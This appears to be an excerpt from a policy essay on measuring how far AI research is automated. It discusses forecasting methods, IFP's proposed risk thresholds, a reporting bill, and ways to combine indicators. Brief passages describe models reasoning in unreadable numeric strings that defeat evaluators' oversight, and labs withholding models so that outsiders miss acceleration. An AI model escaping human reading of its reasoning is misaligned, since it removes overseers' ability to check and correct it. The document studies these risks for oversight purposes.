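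Time horizons are easier to measure, and *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) still treated them as the best single piece of evidence. But nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite length would be enough. Revenue is a better guide to whether AI does valuable work outside tests. The leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index, but revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

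All three methods give similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo finds this somewhat reassuring, but the forecasters chose the inputs and acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views. The arrival of an automated coder would also not distinguish between two of the main scenarios, since people could still decide what it should build.

### Deciding in advance when to act

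In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes an if-then rule to make this broad request specific. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would consult companies and outside experts, then draw up thresholds for unacceptable risk from automated AI research. If a laboratory crossed a threshold, the government would consider how to encourage that laboratory to move staff and chips towards safety research, protection against new threats, or wider use of existing AI.

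IFP wants the plan to exist before anyone needs it, but doesn't argue that current automation justifies such a step. It also suggests that thresholds could help the rival camps compromise, because they disagree partly about how much automation and acceleration is possible. Someone who expects a stall should expect a high threshold to impose very little burden, since no laboratory would reach it.

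IFP gives several examples, which it says are illustrations rather than proposals. One is a limit on how much models improve in a given time on benchmarks they haven't saturated. Others are an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a major encryption system, an AI system that can design and make a biological weapon cheaply, and misalignment incidents that cause a certain amount of harm.

These thresholds would detect different things. A limit on the rate of improvement would detect acceleration, but a laboratory could cross it while people still directed the research. The encryption and biological thresholds concern dangerous abilities, which people could build without automating AI research. A laboratory could also fully automate its AI research without crossing any of these thresholds, if its models improved slowly. That gap may be acceptable when the aim is to prevent harm, but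 a government that wanted to keep people in charge would need a separate threshold for how much people direct the research.

IFP also describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026. It would require reports on internal models that have shown, unprompted, an ability to "materially accelerate or automate" advanced AI research. Officials would have to decide what "materially" means. A low threshold could cover most frontier models already in use, while a high one might produce no reports until a laboratory was close to the closed loop.

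### Three hard cases

Progress could still depend on one human activity while AI did everything else. In *AI 2027*, even when algorithms are improving at ten times the pace they would without AI, removing the remaining people would cut that to five times. Research would be fast with or without them, so its pace alone could not show how much they mattered.

A laboratory could test whether its research still depends on people by randomly choosing some small, contained projects to run without human direction for two weeks. Reviewers would then compare the results with those of supervised projects, without knowing which were which. If the unsupervised projects did much worse, people would still be essential. A gap that shrank with each new model would be an early warning, because the laboratory could see it before handing over its most important work. A record of what researchers do would also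 show whether they were still taking on new kinds of work that AI couldn't do.

Automation could also speed up inside a single laboratory that does not release its best models. In *AI 2027*, a company withholds its main research models from January 2027 and releases only a smaller version that July. Toner and colleagues warn that outsiders might see few signs of this acceleration until its effects were suddenly very large.

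A public capability index could fail to show that a laboratory's progress has accelerated. Suppose a laboratory's models had been gaining 15 points a year and were released a month after they were ready. Over the next year, they gain 30 points, but the release delay grows to six months. The public index would rise by about 16 points, almost the same as before, while the laboratory's best model would be 15 points ahead of anything outsiders could test. The delay is worth reporting alongside the scores, though it could also grow for harmless reasons, such as longer safety testing or a shortage of chips to serve customers.

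So far, competition seems to have limited such secrecy, since a laboratory with close rivals has a strong reason to release its models quickly. *AI 2027* put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that the real lead was at most two months.

Task lists are least useful when a breakthrough changes how AI research works. In March 2027 of the scenario, AI agents help develop a method that lets models reason in long strings of numbers instead of written words. A list of today's research tasks might not include anything like the work that produced it. Compute efficiency would probably jump, because it depends on the result and not on how it was reached. But people could also have made the breakthrough, so the jump wouldn't show that AI had taken over the research. The method would also make oversight harder, since evaluators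 could no longer read the models' reasoning directly.

### Combining two measures

Each of these cases calls for at least two measures, because the most obvious one has more than one explanation.

| Reading | What it leaves open | Second measure that would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI leads most research tasks | Whether the work produces faster progress | Compute efficiency: little improvement would point to a stall |
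| Compute efficiency jumps | Whether people or AI made the discoveries | Share of improvements for which AI deserves the main credit |
| The public index rises at its usual rate | Whether a laboratory has better models it hasn't released | Delay between internal use and public release |
| Internal inference rises steeply | Whether people still choose the work | Share of experiments that AI chooses |
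| The number of researchers falls | Whether AI replaced them or the company cut its budget | Research output and total computing power |

The gain from a second measure can be large. The next table gives illustrative probabilities for two readings, and the last row multiplies them.

| Reading | Stall | Human-directed | Closed loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sustained jump in compute efficiency | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
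| AI chooses most experiments | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.54 |

If the three scenarios start out equally likely, seeing only the jump nearly rules out a stall but leaves the human-directed scenario at 43 per cent and the closed loop at 52 per cent. Seeing only that AI chooses most experiments would put the closed loop at 75 per cent and the stall at 17 per cent. Seeing both would raise the closed loop to 90 per cent.

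Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, within each scenario, one reading doesn't make the other more likely. That would be doubtful if both came from a laboratory that wanted to impress investors, because it might exaggerate both. The pair would be much stronger evidence if an outside evaluator estimated compute efficiency from training records and separately interviewed researchers about who chose each experiment in a random sample.
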